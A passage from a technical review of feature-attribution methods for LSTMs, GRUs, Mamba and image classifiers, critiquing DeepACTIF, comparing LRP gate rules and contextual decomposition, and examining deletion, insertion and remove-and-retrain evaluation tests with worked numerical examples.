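With 10% of the features, the LSTM version of DeepACTIF has a large lead. With 40%, most of the methods are close together.

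In the reported tests, 11 of the 24 comparisons between DeepACTIF and other methods had p-values above 0.05, so they don't support Hosp's statement that the improvements were statistically significant at every feature count. With the top 10% of features, DeepACTIF's results did not differ significantly from those of shuffling (p = 0.30), the fastest setting of SHAP (p = 0.41) or integrated gradients with a reference of zero (p = 0.10).

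The results comparing DeepACTIF with DeepLIFT at 10% contradict each other. DeepACTIF's reported average error is much lower (10.73, against 16.51 for DeepLIFT), and the difference is significant (p = 0.006), but the effect size of +0.62 implies that DeepLIFT did better. In this set of results, a negative effect size means that DeepACTIF had the lower error, as in its comparison with ablation (−0.76). An effect size of this kind always has the same sign as the difference between the averages, so the reported averages and effect size can't both be correct for the same data. The comparison with shuffling has the same problem, with an effect size of +0.28, so DeepACTIF's lead at 10% is uncertain.

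The savings in time are also smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Hosp claims. DeepACTIF took 6.15 seconds per person, compared with 9.38 for integrated gradients, 11.99 for the fastest setting of SHAP, and 65.12 for the most precise setting of SHAP. The savings in memory were larger, with DeepACTIF using 907 MB and integrated gradients using 2,364 MB.

### From hidden units to features

Step 2 of DeepACTIF is the hardest, and Hosp gives no formula for it, saying only that the mapping relies on the layer's input connections. An LSTM unit receives every input feature through four sets of weights, along with the previous hidden state, which already mixes all the features. Different ways of dividing the unit's activation among the features can give different rankings, and there are many such ways.

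For example, suppose there are two units and two features, and each unit has just one weight per feature:

| | Mean activation | Weight from a | Weight from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

Multiplying each activation by the weights gives a total of 1.6 for a and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 for b, so b ranks first. Splitting each activation in proportion to the weights, as Garson's algorithm would, gives about 0.53 for a and 0.47 for b, so a ranks first instead. Neither calculation accounts for what reached the units through the previous hidden state.

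DeepACTIF's input-layer version avoids this step by treating the inputs as the activations. But the scores then depend only on each feature's mean and standard deviation, so they would be the same for any network, even an untrained one. They also depend on where the measurement scale has its zero point. A temperature that averages 20°C with a standard deviation of 5 scores 4, but in kelvins it averages 293 and scores about 59. Hosp normalised the data for each person before training. If this set each feature's mean to zero, as standardising does, every score would be close to zero and the ranking would be mostly arbitrary.

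With 40% of the features, this version still had almost the same error as the fastest setting of SHAP (11.37 versus 11.33). A ranking made without the network can therefore do about as well as one that uses it. This is possible because Roy and colleagues' test involves retraining, which doesn't show what the original network relied on.

The formula itself has a more basic problem, which is that it rewards features for not changing. Suppose sensor A always reads 5, while sensor B alternates between −1 and 1 and the target always equals B's reading. If ε is 0.001, the input-layer scores are:

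| | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Score using absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 5 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Sensor A carries no information but gets a very large score, while sensor B determines the target and gets zero. The published formula uses signed activations. Taking their absolute values first would give B a nonzero score, but A would still rank higher.

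Hidden units can cause the same error. An LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so a unit that is near 1 for distant objects and near −1 for close ones could have a mean of about zero. A unit that always outputs 0.5 would get a very high score, although it does no more than a bias could. The LSTM version may still have found useful features in the eye-tracking data, but the formula gives no reason to expect the same on other data.

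### A separate hidden state for each variable

Another approach is to design the network so that its hidden units never need mapping back to features. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, write that ordinary recurrent networks "blindly blend" all the variables into one hidden state. Their IMV-LSTM gives each variable its own row of hidden units. The network must be trained with this structure, so the method can't explain an existing standard LSTM.

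In the IMV-Tensor version, each row also has its own gates, so the network is a set of parallel LSTMs, one for each variable. Each row makes its own prediction, and the network takes a weighted average. If the wind row predicts 10 with a weight of 0.7 and the pressure row predicts 20 with a weight of 0.3, the final prediction is 13. A second set of weights, one per time step within each row, scores the importance of each time step.

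To compute a variable's importance score, Guo and colleagues multiply its weight in the average by the probability that the variable's own row gave to the true value of the target. They rescale these products to sum to 1 across variables, then average over the training examples. Suppose wind has a weight of 0.7 and its row gave the true value a probability of 0.1, while pressure has a weight of 0.3 and its row gave a probability of 0.4. The products are 0.07 and 0.12, so pressure gets 63% of the importance for that example despite its smaller weight. The score therefore depends on both how much the network used each variable and how well that variable predicts the target.

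A variable can have a high weight without affecting the output. If the wind row predicted 10 with a weight of 0.7 for every wind reading, changing the wind would never change the output.

The other version, IMV-Full, calculates the gates from all the variables together. Scaling a row can carry information from other variables into it, although Guo and colleagues argue that the variables stay separate because gates only scale the rows. If rain closes the gate on the wind row, for example, a zero in that row can mean that it rained, so importance assigned to wind may belong to rain.

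IMV-Tensor prevents this leak, but it can't learn some interactions between variables. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the target is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. IMV-Tensor's prediction is above one half only if s + t is positive, where s depends only on the first toss and t only on the second. The two matching cases together include each value of s and t once, as do the two differing cases, so s + t has the same total over each pair. It therefore can't be negative in both matching cases and positive in both differing ones, and the network must get at least one case wrong. IMV-Full can learn this rule because its gates let one toss change how the network processes the other.

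Such interactions seem to have mattered little in Guo and colleagues' three main datasets, where IMV-Tensor predicted slightly better than IMV-Full. They also retrained IMV-Tensor twice, once on the half of the variables with the highest importance scores and once on the half with the strongest simple correlation with the target. The table shows the average error (root mean squared error).

| Prediction task | All variables | Top half by importance | Top half by correlation |
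|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing | 24.29 | 24.12 | 24.84 |
| Output of a solar power plant | 156.32 | 157.64 | 161.98 |
| Indoor temperature | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Selecting variables by importance score worked better than selecting them by correlation on all three tasks, most clearly for indoor temperature. On the other two tasks, correlation, which doesn't require a network, came within about 3% of the importance scores.

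A variable can be related to the target and still get a low importance score in this network. Dew point and air pressure are both related to air pollution in Beijing and to each other, but only pressure ranked among the most important variables. Guo and colleagues attribute this to pressure alone being enough for an accurate forecast.

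## Tracing recurrent predictions back to earlier inputs

An analyst can score individual time steps, which DeepACTIF does not do, by working backwards from the prediction through the network's states. In an LSTM, this path goes through gates, which shrink some signals and also depend on the input.

### The path from an early input to the output

At each time step t, an LSTM takes the current input xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and makes six calculations:

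| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) |
| New value | zₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ) |

The W and U terms are learned weights and the b terms are biases. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

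An early input can affect the output through two kinds of route. It can add a value to the cell state, which later steps carry forward, or it can change the hidden state, which changes the next step's gates and new values, and so on to the end. The gradient of the output with respect to the early input is the sum over all these routes, and each route contributes a product of factors.

Along the cell state the factors are simply the forget gates. If the cell state changes slightly at step t, the direct effect on the cell state at the last step T is that change multiplied by:

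fₜ₊₁ × fₜ₊₂ × … × (forget gate at step T)

The gradient therefore fades at the same rate as a value stored in the cell, and the rate depends on the learned gates. After 50 steps, forget gates of 0.9 leave about 0.005 of the gradient, while gates of 0.99 leave about 0.6. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes a network in which the first word of a sentence can get as much credit as the last, provided the forget gates are at or close to 1.

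Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradients in LSTMs fade too fast to show which early inputs mattered. Their derivation exaggerates the problem because it multiplies by the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. Along the cell state, those two factors apply only once, at the end. With forget gates of 0.99, output gates of 0.5 and a tanh slope of 1, their formula shrinks the gradient to almost zero after 50 steps, but the correct factor is 0.99^50 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3. Their experiments don't depend on this derivation.

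A gradient that shrinks on its way back to an early input can also be correct. Suppose the forget gate is always 0.5 and the network adds 4, 0 and 2 to a cell over three steps. The cell state is 4, then 2, then 3. The first step contributes only 1 to the final value of 3, so a low score for that step is accurate.

As in other networks, the gradient is misleading when a unit has saturated. If early inputs raise a cell state from 0 to 5 and the gates stay fully open, the final hidden value rises from 0 to almost 1, but tanh is so flat at 5 that the gradient is only about 0.0002.

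### Planted boxes in noise

Ismail and colleagues planted a signal in random noise to test whether saliency maps find early inputs. Each example was a grid of 100 features by 100 time steps. They added 1 to the cells in one box for the first class and subtracted 1 for the second, so only the box indicated the class. They trained several kinds of LSTM and used the absolute gradient as the saliency map.

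The score for a map measures its overlap with the absolute values of the input. It is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each cell, divided by the sum of the larger. Because noise fills the whole grid, even a perfect map would score well below 1.

The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by this overlap score. The early box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle box steps 30 to 70, and the late box the last 30.

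| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling over time | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with mean pooling over time | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

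With two classes, the standard LSTM's accuracy of 53.4% for the early box is barely better than guessing, so the network had not learned to use the box. A saliency map that assigned the box no importance would therefore be correct, and this result can't be used to judge the saliency method.

The middle box is better evidence, because the LSTM was almost always correct there and the overlap was still zero. Thirty steps of noise followed the box, and forget gates of 0.9 would leave only 4% of the gradient after that many steps. The network could still have classified the examples, since the box shifted many cells in the same direction and their small effects would add up.

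Fading over time can't fully explain the low overlap, because the LSTM's overlap was only 0.019 even for the late box, which ran up to the last step. With max pooling, which passes on each hidden unit's highest value from any time step, the overlap was close to zero wherever the box was. The overlap may be low because the score depends on the size of the saliency values as well as their position. A map that marked exactly the right cells, but with very small values, would also score close to zero.

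Ismail and colleagues also measured each map's distance from an ideal one, with 1 in the box and 0 elsewhere. A blank map would score 1 on this measure. For the middle box, the standard LSTM scored 1.003 and the best network 0.891, so the best map was only 11% closer to the ideal than a blank one.

### Input-cell attention

The best network in the table uses input-cell attention, which Ismail and colleagues designed to give early inputs a shorter path to the output. It changes what the LSTM receives at each time step:

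1. Collect all the inputs up to the current step.
2. Use a small extra network to give each of them a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Repeat this with several sets of weights.
3. Calculate a weighted average of the inputs for each set, then average the results.
4. Feed this average into the LSTM in place of the current input.

For example, if the inputs so far are 4, 0 and 2 and their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the LSTM receives 2 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. The first input now reaches the last step with a weight of 0.5, without passing through any forget gates.

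The attention has to cover the whole sequence. When Ismail and colleagues applied it only to the last 10 steps, the saliency lasted longer than in a standard LSTM but eventually vanished. When the box was in a different place in each example, the design's accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary self-attention, which combines the hidden states from all the steps.

The main limitation of input-cell attention is that it changes the model. It can't explain an already trained LSTM, and the new network may use different evidence. When the box came early, the standard LSTM did no better than chance while the new network was always right, so a map from the new network is little help in understanding the standard LSTM.

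A test on brain scans avoids this limitation. The scans recorded people doing a mental task and then resting, and the networks had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period was useless for identifying the task. Yet more than 70% of the features that the standard LSTM's gradients ranked in the top 10% came from the rest period.

Removing those top features lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the features that the input-cell attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The standard LSTM therefore relied on earlier inputs more than its own gradients indicated, and this removal test is stronger evidence than the planted boxes. The gradients may still have measured sensitivity accurately, since changing a recent input can change the output even if that input carries no useful information.

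### Passing relevance through a gate

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's sum. A gate multiplies, so there is no sum to divide, and several rules are possible. Suppose a forget gate of 0.5 multiplies the signal, an old cell state of 2, and their product has a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Relevance of the signal | Relevance of the gate |
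|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional | 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient × value would give 1 to each, for a total of 2, so it counts the product twice.

The proportional rule is unstable when the signal is negative. With a signal of −0.4 and a gate of 0.5, the denominator is only 0.1, so the signal's share is −4 and the gate's is 5. A variant that uses absolute values avoids this, giving shares of 0.44 and 0.56.

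The argument for signal-take-all is that a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues add a mathematical argument, based on seeing LRP as explaining how a value differs from the nearest point where it would be zero. A σ gate is never exactly zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is, and the whole difference is attributed to the signal.

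In the earlier example, where the network adds 4, 0 and 2 to a cell with a forget gate of 0.5, signal-take-all divides the final value of 3 into 1, 0 and 2. The first step receives a relevance of 1 because the forget gates reduce its contribution from 4 to 1. LRP scores therefore also fade along the cell state, but only as fast as the contributions do.

Signal-take-all fails when an input matters because it opens a gate. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward in a simple game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network learned to count coins and used the moneybag to open the input gate that let the counting start. Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and equal rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag, although a little remained in the gate at the first step.

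This LSTM had no forget or output gates. Arras and colleagues suggest simplified designs like this because relevance is easier to trace through them. For example, fixing the forget gate at 1 stops relevance from fading, and connecting the gates only to earlier hidden states means the current input can enter only as a signal. As with input-cell attention, the analyst has to train a new network. That network may need more memory cells to do the same job.

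Some applied work leaves the LSTM gates out of the relevance calculation. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) calls its LSTM rule LRP-0, but the formula splits each hidden unit's relevance among its inputs according to the absolute size of their weights, which is closer to Garson's algorithm. A sensor therefore gets the same share of a unit's relevance whether it reads 0 or 100. The formula also doesn't pass any relevance back through the previous hidden state.

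### Contextual decomposition

W. James Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition in 2018. It runs forwards through the LSTM instead of backwards, and it can score a whole phrase as well as a single word:

1. Choose a word or phrase.
2. Run the LSTM and split every state into two parts, one that comes from the phrase and one that comes from everything else.
3. At the last step, multiply the phrase's part of the hidden state by the output weights for the class.

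With the same additions of 4, 0 and 2, suppose the "phrase" is the first step. Over the three steps, the phrase's part of the cell state is 4, 2 and 1, and the other part is 0, 0 and 2. The two parts sum to the cell state at every step.

Real LSTMs are harder to split because σ and tanh are nonlinear. The method approximates each function with a sum of separate terms. Gates also make splitting harder because the phrase can change a gate that acts on the rest of the text. The result then depends on both parts, so the method needs a rule for assigning it to one of them.

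Contextual decomposition takes a separate pass through the LSTM for each word or phrase, so scoring every word in a 30-word sentence takes 30 passes. LRP scores them all with one forward and one backward pass.

### The arithmetic test

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on a task with known answers. Each input was a sequence of random numbers, two of which were in a separate channel. The LSTM had to add those two numbers or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest.

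In a correct explanation of the output 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the first number has a score of 0.9, the second has a score of −0.6 and every other number has a score of 0. Across many sequences, the first number's score should therefore have a correlation of 1 with the first number, and the second number's score should have a correlation of −1 with the second number. For addition, both correlations should be 1.

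Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single memory cell, and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. All the networks were very accurate, so wrong scores would come from the method rather than the network. The table gives average correlations, with the first number's before the second's. The last column shows the share of total relevance assigned to the two numbers that mattered in the subtraction task.

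| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Relevance on the right numbers, subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99 |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49 |
| LRP, equal | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | 42 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15 |
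| LRP, absolute values | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.01, −0.23 | 15 |

Four methods passed the addition test, but only gradient × input and signal-take-all also passed subtraction. Subtraction is harder because order matters. The network has to keep track of whether the first number has already appeared, and it does this with its gates.

Occlusion is ablation with a reference value of zero. Arras and colleagues suggest that it failed because every training input had two relevant numbers, so the networks didn't work reliably when one was removed. That doesn't fully explain why three quarters of the relevance went to numbers that should have had none. Another likely reason is that every number in the subtraction task was between 0.5 and 1, so setting any of them to zero created an input unlike any in training. In the addition task, the numbers ranged from negative to positive, with zero in the middle.

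For contextual decomposition, Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates had saturated, which would make its approximation of the curves inaccurate.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method works on ordinary LSTMs, which often have hundreds of memory cells. In their later chapter, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all did worse on the same tasks when the LSTM had more than one cell. They suggest that the networks may then have used gates to store the numbers' values, and signal-take-all gives gates no relevance.

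A second experiment used film reviews and an LSTM with a hidden layer of 60 units. Arras and colleagues took sentences that the network had classified correctly, removed up to three words in order of relevance, and measured the fall in accuracy. They put the results on a scale where 0 is random removal and 100 is the result for occlusion based on probabilities:

| Method | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
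| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 |
| Gradient × input | 66 |
| Gradient | 35 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 |
| LRP, equal | −3 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it also works by removing words. Contextual decomposition did well despite failing at subtraction, perhaps because a few strong words often determine a review's sentiment, regardless of their order. Signal-take-all is the only method in this table that did well on both tests. Gradient × input did noticeably worse on the reviews, so it isn't equivalent to signal-take-all LRP in an LSTM, although it matches LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks.

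The signal-take-all scores also made sense for short phrases. Across 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, relevance for the negative class averaged 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. In phrases like "very good", relevance for the very positive class averaged 1.1 for the intensifier and 4.5 for the positive word.

### Recurrent graph networks

In 2026, several groups applied these ideas to temporal graph networks, which process a stream of events between pairs of people or things. Each person or thing is a node with its own memory, a vector that the network updates after every event involving that node. The update usually uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate cell state:

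new state = (1 − update gate) × old state + update gate × new value

LSTMs and GRUs differ less in how well they preserve information over long sequences than Li, Hou and Zhang (2026) suggest in *Capture Timing-Attention of Events in Clinical Time Series*. They write that the LSTM's cell state preserves information while the GRU's hidden state decays exponentially. But the GRU's factor (1 − update gate) does the same job as the LSTM's forget gate, so an update gate of 0.01 preserves as much per step as a forget gate of 0.99. An LSTM's cell state also decays exponentially if its forget gates stay below 1.

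Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) used signal-take-all to pass relevance back through the node memories. In one test, they simulated a disease spreading among 500 people and trained a network to predict who was infected. A good explanation should find the chain of meetings that carried the infection to a particular person. They measured how often the top-ranked meetings contained a complete chain, averaged over different numbers of meetings.

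| Method | Complete chains found |
|---|---|
| LRP through the memories | 0.844 |
| Occlusion | 0.352 |
| Gradient × input | 0.125 |
| LRP without the memory updates | 0.104 |

The first and last rows use the same LRP rules, so the difference between them shows how much of the evidence passes through the memories. The experiment doesn't show that signal-take-all is the best gate rule, because Xiong and colleagues didn't test the others.

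On a dataset of 468,558 political events, LRP did better than gradient × input when the test removed the top-ranked events, but slightly worse when the test started with no events and added the top-ranked ones. LRP took about 20 minutes, while occlusion would have taken an estimated 325 days because it needs a separate run for every event.

Scores for single events can also miss a chain whose events matter only in combination. In one simulated outbreak, two of the three meetings in the true chain had positive relevance and the third had negative relevance. When Xiong and colleagues scored sets of three meetings together, the true chain ranked first.

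*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also traces relevance back through GRU memories and gives none to the gates. It divides each memory's relevance between the old state and the new value in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if the update gate is 0.25, the old state 0.8 and the new value 0.4, the new state is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The old state therefore gets 6/7 of the relevance, which the method then traces to earlier events.

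On nine datasets, the events this method selected reproduced the network's predictions better than events selected by four other methods. Tracing further back didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 2 to 10 updates, results on two datasets improved at first and then got worse, while results on two others were best with low limits. They attribute this to the growing number of candidate events, which makes the important ones harder to pick out.

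*Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) uses plain gradients instead. To explain why a network flagged a connection as suspicious, the method finds the past snapshot of the graph whose hidden state has the largest gradient. Altering that snapshot changed the score by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.074 for a random snapshot.

The test is small, with 10 connections in each of four groups and two repeats. Random choice is also a weak comparison. Gradients often shrink further back in time, so the method may mostly pick the latest of the five snapshots it considers. Always choosing the latest snapshot would be a better baseline.

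### Mamba

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, updates its hidden state without a tanh:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

output = Cₜhₜ

Here Aₜ works like a forget gate and Bₜ like an input gate. The network calculates A, B and C from the input, so an input can change the output directly, as a signal, and indirectly, by changing A, B and C.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found that gradient × input scores in Mamba don't sum to the network's output. They traced the problem to three places and changed the backward pass at each:

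- **The recurrence.** They treat A, B and C as constants, so all the relevance follows the signal. This is signal-take-all again.
- **The activation function.** Mamba uses SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own σ value. They treat the σ value as a constant.
- **The output gate.** Mamba multiplies the output of the recurrence by a gate calculated from the same input, and gradient × input counts this product twice. They give each side half of the relevance.

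With these changes, the scores nearly summed to the output, and most of the difference was due to biases. The method is easy to implement because an analyst only has to mark some values as constants and then calculate gradient × input as usual.

The equal rule works at Mamba's output gate, although it did badly in LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got worse results when they treated one side of the product as a constant, as signal-take-all does. A likely reason is that Mamba's output gate is the output of a SiLU, which can be large instead of staying between 0 and 1, so the gate can carry information as well as control the flow.

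*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) applies a similar approach to Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images. It points out that the recurrence is linear once A, B and C are fixed, so relevance passes through it easily. But fixing them brings back the moneybag problem. If a word makes the network discard everything before it by setting Aₜ close to zero, that word receives no relevance through the recurrence for doing so.

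## Testing whether an importance ranking is right

The correct importance ranking for a real network is unknown, so researchers test rankings indirectly. They remove features and measure how the output changes, retrain the network without the top features, randomise the network, plant features whose importance they know in advance, or compare the ranking with human annotations. Each test checks a different claim, so a ranking can pass one and fail another.

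### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers by masking random parts of the image, proposed two tests that are now common. Both use the ranking to alter an image step by step and record the class probability after each step:

- Deletion removes the pixels from the image, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small.
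- Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability rises quickly and the area is large.

The two tests can favor different rankings. Suppose a network's score is the larger of a and b, plus half of c. All three inputs are 1, so the score is 1.5. Removing an input means setting that input to 0.

| Ranking | Score after deleting 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs | Score after inserting 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs |
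|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 |
| c, a, b | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

The first ranking does better on insertion because *a* alone supplies most of the score. The second does better on deletion because removing *a* changes nothing while *b* is present. Of the six possible rankings, the two that do best on insertion do worst on deletion. Insertion tests whether the top features are enough to produce the score, and deletion tests whether the score depends on them.

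This conflict occurs in real comparisons too. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested ten class activation mapping methods on 180 brain scans. The multi-scale version of their SVD-Fusion CAM, which combines two layers, had the best insertion score (0.847) but only the seventh-best deletion score (0.510). They explain that when a map is finely detailed, the deletion test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid block. They add that removing tissue creates scans unlike any in the training data, and conclude that the poor score reflects a flaw in the test rather than in the map.

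That may be right. On ordinary photographs, where they consider deletion more reliable, HiResCAM came first and multi-scale SVD-Fusion CAM second on both tests. But insertion also uses unfamiliar images, including the one it starts from, so the same objection applies to the test their method won. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image.

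*Making Sense of Dependence* also states that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The brain scan results are nearly the opposite, as are those in *TimeREISE* (2022), where spiky gradient maps of time series did better on insertion. A reader therefore can't correct for a map's shape with a simple rule.

#### What replaces the removed pixels

A convolutional filter needs a number at every position, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the replacement matters. Its breast MRI classifier was a transformer, which can leave out an image patch altogether. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better.

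| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Lowest value in the scan | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than random and HiResCAM was slightly worse. When the patches were left out instead, the same maps from both methods were clearly better than random.

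The "black" value was far below any value in the scans. The classifier had three classes, so if its output hadn't depended on the scans, its average probability for the correct class would have been about 0.33. The random score of 0.355 is so close to this that the black patches probably ruined the predictions almost immediately, whatever the order. In that case, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

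An ordinary convolutional network can't skip patches this way, so testers have to choose a filler. Reporting results for several fillers at least shows whether the choice matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two fillers in its main evaluation.

#### Why a random control matters

An insertion or deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking on the same images. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), which share two authors, ran insertion and deletion tests on small convolutional networks, using blurring as the filler. *AgroVisNet* classified diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd.

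| Study | Test | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Sign language | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Plant disease | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.225 |
| Plant disease | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.925 to 0.932 | 0.902 |

The plant disease maps have the higher insertion scores, but a random ranking did almost as well, and the maps did worse than random on deletion. Without the random control, 0.93 would look like the best result in the table, even though the sign language maps are much better supported.

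Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of each image and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for these images. Their explanation is plausible, but it also reveals a problem with the control. Random deletion disrupts the texture of the whole leaf with small holes, whereas deletion guided by a heatmap removes one area and leaves the rest intact. A fairer control would remove a region of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the image, for example by using the heatmap of a different image.

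#### Optimising for the test

A high score is weaker evidence if the method was designed to get one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves directly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but does so to examine what happens inside the network. It points out that a high insertion score shows the restored pixels are enough for a confident prediction, but not that the network reaches it through the same internal computation as it does for the whole image. For example, a network might recognise a whole dog mainly by its face but recognise a few restored patches by the texture of the fur.

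Average drop measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted region remains. It is even easier to game, because a heatmap that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of earlier criticism.

### Retraining without the top features

If altered images confuse a network because it never saw any in training, one solution is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this "remove and retrain", or ROAR:

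1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10% in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking. A random ranking again serves as the control.

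In the random control, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the model rather than from the loss of information.

On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients harmed performance no more than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of the image and calculate an attribution for each. VarGrad then takes the variance of these attributions, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, did worse than a single attribution.

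#### A different network

These results are weaker evidence against the rankings than they appear, because ROAR trains a new network and never tests the one that the rankings describe. In the first section's example of two identical sensors, a faithful ranking places the sensor that the network uses higher. When ROAR removes that sensor, the new network uses the other one instead, so the faithful ranking appears useless. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often carry much the same information, so this problem could be common. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last duplicate is removed.

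Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two networks with artificial data. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as features were removed, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With ROAR, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove. They conclude that the ROAR result was correct.

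But all 16 features shared the same source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 features to cancel it. If one feature is the signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The original model relied on the 12 features for this, so removing them did spoil its predictions. Both tests were therefore correct, but the test without retraining measured a property of the model, while ROAR measured a property of the data.

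#### The shape of the hole

ROAR can also misjudge a ranking because of where the missing pixels are. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If the ranking is good, ROAR removes the object's pixels and leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can infer the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good ranking gets a bad score.

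They split the information about the class that remains in an altered image into three parts:

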